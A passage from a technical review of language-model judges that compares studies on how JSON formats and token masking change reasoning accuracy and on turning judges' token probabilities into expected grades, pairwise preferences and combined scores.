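In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 got almost no answers right on Last Letter. Tam and colleagues found that every reply put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered first and explained afterwards. When Llama was asked for JSON on the same task, its accuracy was 42 points lower than in plain text, but only 0.15% of its replies failed to parse, so parsing errors were not the main cause of the drop.

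On the diagnosis task, all three models did better in JSON mode than in plain text. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented errors in selecting one. Choosing a verdict from a short list is more like this task than like the letter puzzle, unless the judge has to calculate something first.

In November 2024, .txt, the developer of Outlines, published a reply by Kurt titled *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prompts were not comparable. One of the JSON-mode prompts told Llama to "use the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or naming any fields. Kurt wrote a prompt that described the format, included a solved example, and allowed up to 250 characters of reasoning before the answer. With this prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on Last Letter with structured output and 73% without it. On GSM8K, it scored 78% with structured output and 77% without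 it.

Kurt's objection to the prompts is sound, and the large losses disappeared in the reruns. The evidence that constraints improve accuracy is weaker, since the 4-point gain on 150 puzzles amounts to six answers, and .txt has a commercial interest in the result. Kurt also found that the score depended on how answers were extracted. The same recorded plain-text replies scored 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers, and 61% with looser patterns.

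Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, found that a cause of Gemini's poor results was Google's Python library, which sorted schema fields alphabetically and so put "answer" before "reasoning". Castillo renamed the answer field "solution", which restored the intended order. With this change and better prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 93.0% on GSM8K and 81.3% on Last Letter with an enforced schema, close to its plain-text scores of 93.7% and 82.7%. On a task of tracking objects as people swap them, the schema still lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 86.2%. Google has since released a new library that appears to fix the sorting.

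### The cost of asking for a format

In 2026, Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of the mask. They gave ten models competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered in free text, with a prompt that requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, or with such a prompt and a mask that enforced the format. The table shows average accuracy in free text and the change from it in percentage points, with the models' separate thinking mode switched off.

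| Model | Free text | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
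| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

For the six open models (the first six in the table), requesting the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average in a comparison with matched prompts, and adding the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Adding examples or a schema description to the prompt did not remove most of the loss.

The likely reason is again that the models reasoned less. Of the formatted replies, 71% were shorter than the same model's free-text reply to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong most often when the format made a reply much shorter or much longer.

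Three newer closed models lost nothing on average when the prompt only requested a format. The large loss for GPT-5.4 nano under enforcement came from formats other than JSON. With XML, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output covered mainly JSON. Only JSON enforcement was available for Claude and Grok.

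Fan argues that the cost depends on how close a task is to the limit of what a model can do. To check whether a long prompt was to blame, Fan compared a detailed JSON schema with instructions of similar content that asked for ordinary prose. The schema had fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. These are the accuracies on the competition problems, averaged over three runs:

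| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's 36-point drop came from the token limit. At 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON replies were cut off. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below free reasoning. None of GPT-4o-mini's replies reached the 2,048-token limit, and raising the limit barely improved its accuracy, so the limit doesn't explain its drop.

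The size of the schema also affected the scores. With a single reasoning field before the answer, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o-mini 58.3%, about the same as or better than their free-reasoning scores in that experiment. The schema for a judge that needs only a rationale and a verdict is closer to this one than to the detailed schema.

The results for the strongest models are less certain. Sonnet's score with the detailed schema was stable at first, but fell to 60% and 63% in later reruns while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes this to a change in the service. On 133 problems from the AIME competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% with free reasoning and 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only with free reasoning and three only with JSON, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). Turning on extended thinking raised the JSON score to 94.7%.

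### The cost of enforcing it

Nguyen and colleagues tested the mask by comparing results with and without it, using the same prompt and expected format. In one arrangement, the model reasoned inside a JSON field. In another, it reasoned in free text and then wrote a short JSON answer. The mask also required the answer to be a non-negative whole number. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for four of the models.

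| Model | Inside JSON: no mask | Inside JSON: mask | Free, then JSON: no mask | Free, then JSON: mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.2% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 93.9% |

The mask never lowered accuracy here, but the largest gains depend on how Nguyen and colleagues scored replies. They counted JSON inside a code fence, a pair of markers that many models put around code, as malformed and therefore wrong. Without the mask, only 0.2% of Gemma's JSON replies parsed. Many programs remove code fences automatically, so the mask would improve their accuracy less.

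Restricting the answer's content helped more reliably than enforcing the format. On Last Letter with free reasoning, enforcing JSON left Llama 3 8B at 53.6%, but also requiring the answer to be exactly four letters raised its score to 71.0%. When the model had to reason inside JSON, it scored only 2.0% even with both constraints. Masking can therefore improve results with a format that is still a poor choice for the task.

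In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues about what causes the loss. The experiment used 200 GSM8K problems and five random seeds, with thinking mode off.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

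Requesting JSON helped two models and lowered the third's score by 3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered Llama's by another 25.3. Verma describes the gpt-oss result as noisier. In an earlier run, Qwen's free-text accuracy was 27.2% because thinking mode was on and the replies ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. As with Haiku's result, the effect of a token limit can easily be mistaken for an effect of the format.

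*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) also found large effects in both directions when models produced records such as orders and invoices. The constraint raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75%, but lowered the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4 405B from 92.5% to 35.0%.

### Where the conflict comes from

Part of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Fan varied the requested format and did not test token masking, so those losses can't be attributed to the mask. Nguyen and colleagues compared masked and unmasked replies to the same request, so a loss caused by the request would affect both. Both sets of results fit Lee and colleagues' finding that the request causes most of the loss.

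The effect of requesting JSON also varies by task. Qwen3 8B lost 9.1 points on competition maths in Lee and colleagues' tests, but gained 4.2 points on school maths in Verma's. Fan found that JSON changed GSM8K scores by at most 4 points.

Verma's 25-point loss from enforcement is harder to reconcile with the other results. At each step, masking divides the probability of each permitted token by the total probability of all permitted tokens. That total is never more than 1, so masking cannot make a permitted output less likely. If only the mask changes, the share of replies that are both well-formed and correct cannot fall, so any loss must come from replies that broke the format but still received credit.

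Suppose that, without a mask, 50% of a judge's replies are JSON with the correct verdict, 30% reason in prose before giving the correct verdict, and 20% are wrong. With a mask, the judge can no longer begin in prose, and it gets only half of the cases it previously answered that way right, so its accuracy is 65%. That is a gain of 15 points if the scorer had rejected the prose replies (50% accuracy without the mask), but a loss of 15 points if it had accepted them (80%).

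Lee and colleagues scored replies leniently. If a reply did not parse, they searched its text for the answer, and for maths they had another model compare the reply with the correct solution. Masking raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

The same explanation probably applies to Verma's Llama result, if the prompts were identical and the engine worked correctly. Verma does not list the schema's fields. If the only field was the answer, the mask would have blocked any reasoning that Llama otherwise wrote before the JSON. Verma's test of function calls supports this explanation, because all of Llama's calls were already valid without a mask and enforcing the schema did not change its accuracy. Hermes's drop could also come from lenient scoring, a different prompt or a faulty engine.

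### What the no-harm proof leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking does no harm when the preceding reasoning is held fixed. Their proof therefore doesn't cover a format that leads the model to reason less or not at all. They leave open what happens when the constraint also restricts the reasoning, since it could block a line of thought that would have led to the right answer. In one test, forcing the reply to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped but lowered one model's accuracy on competition maths by 6.6 points.

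The proof also requires the constraint to permit the correct answer in the form the model would write it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this condition on film reviews, with a prompt that asked for "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When the mask allowed only alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, although the model could still express the right opinion. A developer who renames a label in the schema should therefore rename it in the prompt too.

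The proof concerns the probability of an answer, so it applies to sampling. Most of the experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If that token is permitted, it remains the most probable after masking, so the mask cannot change a reply that already follows the format. Malformed replies counted as wrong, so those experiments could hardly have shown a loss, and only the size of the gains is informative. However, making the right answer more probable does not guarantee that greedy decoding will return it. In the earlier film example, masking made "positive" more likely, but greedy decoding returned "very positive".

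### Giving a judge room to reason

The simplest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the verdict field:

`{"reasoning":"...","verdict":"unsupported"}`

The model writes the fields in order, so the reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first. A library may rearrange the fields, so a developer should check their order in the actual output. The token limit should also leave enough room for both. The experiments on field order described here used puzzles and maths problems, so the effect on a judge may be larger or smaller. A developer can measure it by running the judge on the same labelled cases with each order. On a grading scale, reasoning can also change how widely the judge spreads its grades.

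A second option is to leave the reasoning unconstrained and apply the mask only to the verdict. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the model writes freely until it produces the end token. The software then turns on the mask instead of stopping, and the model writes the JSON answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens. With the mask, the method had the best or equal-best GSM8K score for all nine models tested on it.

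Prompting alone can produce a similar sequence. Fan asked models to think first and then write the JSON in the same reply. On the competition problems, this raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for free reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6% for free reasoning.

Models with a thinking mode already write their reasoning separately from the visible reply. Lee and colleagues found that, with thinking on, formatting lowered the open models' scores by at most 3 points on any of the reasoning tasks, compared with free-text replies also written after thinking. Turning thinking on significantly raised accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 11.

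In two-pass formatting, a model first answers in ordinary text, from a prompt that doesn't mention a format. In a second call, the same or another model converts that answer to JSON, with or without a mask. Tam and colleagues found that accuracy was nearly the same as with plain text, apart from some conversion errors by Llama 3 8B. In Lee and colleagues' tests, two-pass formatting significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in only 2. The method roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds delay, which may matter for a judge that monitors a live service.

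Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, propose a related method called draft-conditioned constrained decoding:

1. A model writes a free-text draft $y$ in response to the prompt $x$.
2. The software adds the draft to the context, and the same model or a smaller one writes the final output from both $x$ and $y$.
3. During this second generation, the usual mask enforces the format.

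The draft can make the permitted tokens more likely, although it does not change which tokens are permitted. If the permitted tokens have total probability $Z$ at some step, masking changes the distribution by a KL divergence of $\log(1/Z)$. A model that would otherwise begin with "The answer is" gives an opening brace little probability, so forcing the brace causes a large change. After a draft that already contains the solution, the model is more likely to start the JSON without being forced.

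In one example, the model has to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ and return only an answer field. Standard constrained decoding returned 27, the intermediate value of $2x-1$. When the model wrote a draft first, it returned the correct answer, 14. Drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5% across six models and four datasets. On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter model improved from 15.2% to 39.0%.

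Reducing the distortion probably doesn't explain all of these gains. When the baseline has a single answer field, as in the example, the draft also adds reasoning that the baseline lacked. Lee and colleagues found that the mask accounts for little of the loss, which suggests that the added reasoning matters more than the reduced distortion.

### When the rationale does not explain the verdict

A rationale written before the verdict can influence it, but the verdict does not have to follow from it. In an example from the Last Letter task, Nguyen and colleagues show a model that correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". Requiring four letters corrected the answer to "oyaa". A length rule like this can't catch a mismatch between a judge's rationale and its verdict, because the format allows both "supported" and "unsupported" after any rationale.

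A reasoning field may also contain text that had little effect on the verdict. One label may have been the most likely from the start, and the model may have written an argument for it. A rationale that follows the verdict is always an explanation after the fact. It may still point a reviewer to the right passage, but it does not record how the model reached the verdict.

A developer can test how much a rationale matters by editing it and reading the verdict's probabilities again. For the library answer, the developer could write in the rationale that, according to the passage, the library has been on Mill Street since 1931. If the judge still gives "unsupported" a high probability, its verdict depends more on the passage than on the rationale. If it switches to "supported", the rationale affects the verdict, so a mistake in the rationale can also make the verdict wrong.

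## Why judges are asked for fixed verdicts, and how verdicts become scores

A person can learn from a judge's rationale, but software that uses a judge usually needs a number. A benchmark averages verdicts over thousands of answers, which is impossible with paragraphs of criticism. A training run needs a reward for each answer, or at least a decision about which of two answers is better. A safety filter compares a score with a threshold before it blocks a message. A verdict from a fixed list meets all three needs because each label can stand for a number. If "supported" counts as 1 and "unsupported" as 0, the average over a test set is the pass rate, although the judge's errors can bias it.

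General models suit this work because a new criterion needs only a new prompt. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance by describing each criterion in the prompt. They compared the grades with human ratings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.514, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier method, a smaller model trained for evaluation. A developer who wants to grade politeness instead can write a definition and start the same day, but still needs labelled examples to find out how well the judge applies it.

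### Verdicts in filters, training and oversight

Many safety classifiers are language models whose first output token is the decision. Meta's Llama Guard, which checks messages to and from a chatbot, begins its reply with "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts such a model to a local language, uses the probability of that token as the classifier's score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) applies the restricted softmax to the same two tokens and flags a message when the probability of "unsafe" reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. With the same model and prompt, a service for children might set the threshold at 0.2 and a tool for crime novelists at 0.8.

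The usual threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test in Southeast Asian languages, measured F1, which combines the share of unsafe messages that were flagged with the share of flagged messages that were unsafe. For two specialised models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. Changing the threshold had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, a general model, which flagged too many messages at most settings. An adjustable threshold is useful only if the model gives different probabilities to clear and doubtful cases.

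*OpenGuardrails* points out that the first-token method fails for a safety model that starts its reply with a tag, as in "Safety: Safe", because the first token belongs to the tag and not the verdict. A developer would have to read the probabilities after the tag instead.

*PGuard* (2026) doesn't generate any tokens to give its verdict. While a chatbot writes its reply, a small classifier reads the chatbot's internal state at each token and estimates the risk of the text so far. The chatbot already computes this state to predict the next token, so it doesn't have to run again. The classifier has separate thresholds for questions and replies, and for text with and without images. It can stop a harmful reply partway through, but unlike a judge that only reads text, it needs access to the chatbot's internals.

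Developers also use verdicts to choose training data. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models to recover after their reasoning has become unsafe. A safety model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks partly written reasoning and selects unsafe examples for a training buffer. It flags a text as unsafe only after two consecutive unsafe verdicts. In a test on 2,935 partial texts, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, 94.2% of the texts it flagged were unsafe, but it classified only 65.7% of all the texts correctly.

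The high precision is less impressive than it looks because the published error counts imply that about 88% of the texts were unsafe. Flagging every text would therefore have reached 88% precision. The counts also imply that the model flagged about 30% of the safe texts and missed about a third of the unsafe ones. Missed examples do little harm when the aim is to fill a buffer, since training can use others, but a filter with the same error rates would let about a third of the unsafe texts through.

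Other judges, often called verifiers, check whether a solution is correct. Gulati and Wunder tested one on maths problems, with the probability of "Yes" as its score. In rubric-based training, a judge grades each answer against written criteria. The grade becomes the reward or is used to choose which of two answers the model should learn to prefer.

### Three forms of verdict

A binary verdict answers a yes-or-no question about one text. For the library example, the schema is:

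```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "verdict": {"enum": ["supported", "unsupported"]}
  },
  "required": ["verdict"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`enum` lists the permitted values, and the last two lines require the field and forbid any other fields. The program can use the label, or use the probability of "supported" as a score between 0 and 1.

A pairwise verdict compares two answers to the same question:

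```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "winner": {"enum": ["A", "B", "tie"]}
  },
  "required": ["winner"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A benchmark can count a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and report the average as a win rate. Longer lists of verdicts also record how much better one answer is. *PopAlign* (2024) has GPT-4 choose among five labels, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". The prompt also tells the judge to write its own answer to the question before comparing the other two. Because the order of the answers can influence the verdict, developers often run the comparison in both orders.

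A graded verdict places one text on a scale:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "grade": {"enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]}
  },
  "required": ["grade"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema could also ask for a whole number between 1 and 5, but a list of allowed grades works even if the engine doesn't support number ranges. The prompt should explain what each grade means. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) compares answers with a reference on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means moderate relevance with inaccuracies, 3 means agreement with minor omissions, and 4 means complete accuracy.

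Grades let a program compare answers that the judge graded separately. Grading 100 answers takes 100 calls, while comparing every pair once would take 4,950. The disadvantage is that many answers get the same grade.

### The most likely grade and the expected grade

Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 5 and gives each grade these probabilities:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely grade | Expected grade |
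|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 | 3.55 |
| Second answer | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.45 |

With greedy decoding, both answers get a 4, and the program treats them as equally good. But the judge nearly gave the first answer a 3 and the second a 5. The expected grade keeps this difference by weighting each grade $s$ by its probability:

$$\text{expected grade} = \sum_{s} s \; p(s \mid x)$$

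For the first answer, this is 3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.55 = 3.55.

*G-Eval* introduced this score for LLM judges because they were giving the same grade to summaries of different quality. One grade often dominated, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the models mostly returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. The weighting raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 with GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 with GPT-4.

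At the time, OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-4, so Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled 20 grades at temperature 1 and averaged them. This works with any service, but the estimate is rough because a grade with a probability of 0.05 never appears in 20 samples about 36% of the time. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* still used 20 samples in 2025.

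When token probabilities are available, one call to the judge is enough to compute an average score. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. GPT-4o grades their replies from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. If it gives 30 a probability of 0.6 and 40 a probability of 0.4, the score is the weighted average, 34.

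That formula is correct only if each number is a single token and the numbers together have all the probability. If 10% of the probability goes to other tokens and the rest goes to 4, the score is 3.6 instead of 4. Dividing by the total probability of the allowed numbers corrects this. OpenAI reports probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position, so the less likely grades can also be missing on a scale this long.

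In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) criticise the original method for leaving out this normalisation and apply a softmax instead. But their printed formula exponentiates the probabilities rather than the logits, and taken literally, it would pull every score towards the middle of the scale. The grades of 3.55 and 4.45 would become about 3.1 and 3.3.

The two kinds of grade also serve different purposes. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) call them hard and soft scores. They prove that if the judge's probabilities match the distribution of human grades, the expected grade has the lowest mean squared error, while the most likely grade has the best chance of matching a human grade exactly. The most likely grade may therefore be better for reporting a rubric level to a person, and the expected grade is usually better for ranking answers.

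Averaging also assumes that the steps of the scale are equal. On the scale from 0 to 4, if the judge's probability is split evenly between "inaccuracies" and "complete accuracy", the answer gets a 3, the grade for "minor omissions", which may be a poor description of it. Averaging human ratings causes a similar problem when people disagree. An ordinary judge's probabilities need not reflect how much people disagree, so *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to match the whole distribution of human ratings.

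### What the expected grade adds

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared taking a judge's most likely verdict with averaging over the probabilities it gives to each verdict. They used pairs of answers where people had chosen the better one, 2,985 from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which all human judges agreed. Four language models, acting as judges, graded answers from 1 to 9 separately, graded both in one prompt, or named the better one. A correct choice counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Averaging scored higher than taking the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons.

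The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges graded each answer separately.

| Judge | Reasoning first: most likely | Reasoning first: expected | No reasoning: most likely | No reasoning: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

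Most of the gain from using the expected grade comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o graded without reasoning, its most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs, and the expected grade picked the right answer in 72% of those. Since a tie already counted as half correct, this adds about 3.7 percentage points, nearly all of the 4-point gain. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

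Subtracting a penalty for the chance that a grade falls below the average raised accuracy slightly further, to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama. The penalty favours an answer that is reliably good over one that might be excellent or poor.

*TrustJudge* examines whether a judge's grades agree with its own pairwise verdicts. The two conflict when the judge grades one answer higher but doesn't prefer it in a direct comparison, or grades both the same but prefers one. The test used 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard.

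| Judge | Conflicts: single grade | Conflicts: earlier weighting | Conflicts: new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

The new method uses a 100-point grading scale, normalises the probabilities and converts the expected grade back to a five-point scale. The earlier weighting already gave most of the improvement, so using the expected grade matters more than these refinements.

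Fewer conflicts do not necessarily mean better grades. Equal grades count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so even breaking ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts. The new method made the judges more consistent but only slightly more accurate. Wang, Song and colleagues found that its scores were closer than the single grade to a reference verified by people in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge and the scale.

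They also tested the grades as a training signal. A judge graded several models' answers to 5,000 questions, and the grades determined which answers Llama 3.1 8B should prefer in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with those of a reference model. Llama's win rate was 7.95% before training, 20.93% after training on five-point grades, and 24.16% after training on expected grades from the 100-point scale. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 8.07%, 15.09% and 18.76%.

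So training on the judge's preferences produced most of the improvement, and using the better score added 3 to 4 points. The experiment changed the scale and the readout together, so it doesn't separate their effects. The result was also evaluated by a language model that may share the preferences of the judge that supplied the training signal.

*G-Eval* reports that GPT-4 graded GPT-3.5's summaries higher than human-written ones on average, even in the cases where people preferred the human summary. A model trained on such grades could learn to write more like a language model instead of writing better summaries. The evidence was preliminary, and people agreed very little with one another when they compared those summaries.

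### Averaging pairwise verdicts

Pairwise verdicts also lose information when a program keeps only the top label. A common procedure runs the comparison in both orders and declares a tie if the two verdicts differ. *TrustJudge* instead adds the probabilities from the two orders. The columns in the invented example below refer to the answers, not their positions in the prompt.

| | First answer better | Tie | Second answer better |
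|---|---|---|---|
| First answer shown first | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second answer shown first | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The common procedure would return a tie because the top labels differ between the two orders. The sum favours the first answer because the judge preferred that answer in one order more strongly than it preferred the second answer in the other.

This reduced contradictions among comparisons, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of five-answer groups containing a contradiction fell from 15.22% under the common procedure to 4.40% under the new one. Agreement with the reference rose from 80.42% to 81.61% for the 70B model, and from 72.06% to 78.91% for the three-billion-parameter Llama.

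Ties again explain part of the result. Most contradictions had the form "A equals B and B equals C, but A beats C", which becomes rare when the judge rarely declares a tie. A tie also counted as an error whenever the reference had a winner. If two answers are equally good, a developer may want to keep the tie. *TrustJudge* allows this by having the program return a tie when the two highest totals differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

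### Reasoning narrows the distribution

The expected grade helps only if the judge assigns substantial probability to several grades, and a judge that reasons first often concentrates the probability on one. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the standard deviation of the grades after rescaling them to between 0 and 1. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, it was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 when the judge wrote a short explanation first. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 0.101 and 0.060.

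When the judges graded answers and the program used the expected grade, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. For Llama, as the table above shows, it raised the accuracy of the expected grade by 6.6 points, but that of the most likely grade by only 2.6. Much of the benefit therefore depends on reading the probabilities, so leaving out the reasoning would help less with a service that returns only the text of the verdict.

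When the judges instead had to name the better of two answers, the three smaller ones relied heavily on reasoning. Without it, Prometheus 2's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Having the judge grade both answers in the same prompt avoided most of this loss, perhaps because the two grades act as intermediate steps.

These experiments used brief explanations and models from 2024. According to *From Generation to Judgment*, later work made judges more accurate and fairer by letting them reason more, including by using models trained to reason at length. But such training doesn't always help. In *TrustJudge*, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave grades that conflicted with its comparisons in 58.75% of cases, about twice as often as the ordinary model. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training focused on mathematics damaged the model's ability to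 judge.

A developer can combine the two approaches by sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging their grades. Differences between the chains should restore some of the information lost when a single chain commits the judge to one view of the answer, but this requires several calls. For criteria that don't require calculation, reading the probabilities without reasoning takes much less computation.

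### Combining several judges

The expected grade also discards how a judge's probability is spread across the grades. A judge that gives grades 1 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each has the same expected grade, 2, as a judge that gives grade 2 a probability of 1.

*JudgeMoE* keeps this information when it combines judges. It merges their full distributions and computes the expected grade afterwards. If judge $j$ gives grade $k$ the probability $p_k^{(j)}$, the combined probability is

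$$q_k \propto \prod_j \left(p_k^{(j)}\right)^{\alpha_j / T}$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and a small network trained on human grades sets them separately for each example. The temperature $T$ is 0.7, which sharpens the result.

Multiplying the judges' probabilities favors grades they agree on, but it also lets any one judge nearly veto a grade by giving it a probability close to zero. Suppose two judges have equal weight and $T$ is 1. One gives grade 4 a probability of 0.8 and grade 3 a probability of 0.2, and the other gives them 0.001 and 0.999. The combined probability of grade 4 is about 0.06, while an ordinary average would be 0.40. A weak judge contributed to this kind of failure on one set of translations graded from 1 to 5. Combining all six judges with equal weights gave a correlation with human grades of almost zero, although the best single judge reached 0.141. Keeping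 only two judges and retraining the weights raised the combined correlation to 0.165.

Liu, James and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, helpfulness and translation. Soft scores beat hard scores in most runs. Across the ten original combinations of dataset and scale, the average correlation was 0.304 when the judges' scores were combined with equal weights, 0.341 for the best single judge in each case, and 0.383 when the scores were combined with learned weights. The gain from learned weights over the best single judge was not statistically significant on these ten combinations, but it was after they added six more.

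The gains are limited because the judges make similar mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.78 between their errors. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, each beat the six small judges combined on three of four test sets. The six judges need roughly 1.43 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3.2, estimated from active parameters. Combining small judges makes most sense when a developer must run them locally or already has their grades.

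### When good scores choose badly

A judge whose grades correlate well with human ratings can still be poor at best-of-n selection, where a model writes several answers to one prompt and the judge picks which to use. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 graded four answers to each prompt on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the grades with reference scores supplied with the data.

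Across all answers, the correlation between grades and reference scores was 0.47. But GPT-5's highest grade went to the best answer in only 31.6% of cases, when picking at random would succeed in about 25%. Landesberg also measured how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}}$$

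Each term is the average reference score of the chosen answers. The recovery was 21.0% of the possible gain.

The overall correlation is misleading because some prompts are easier than others. All four answers to an easy prompt tend to get high scores from both the judge and the reference. This agreement raises the correlation but doesn't help to choose among the four. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

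Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available grades, and it gave equal grades to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same grade, the program has to pick one at random, and the expected score is about 0.74 instead of 0.90.

Five other judges showed the same gap on a sample of 500 prompts.

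| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The choice of test answers can hide a judge's difficulty in telling similar answers apart. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, but it was no better at distinguishing similar answers. A developer should therefore test a judge on answers as close in quality as the ones it will choose between.

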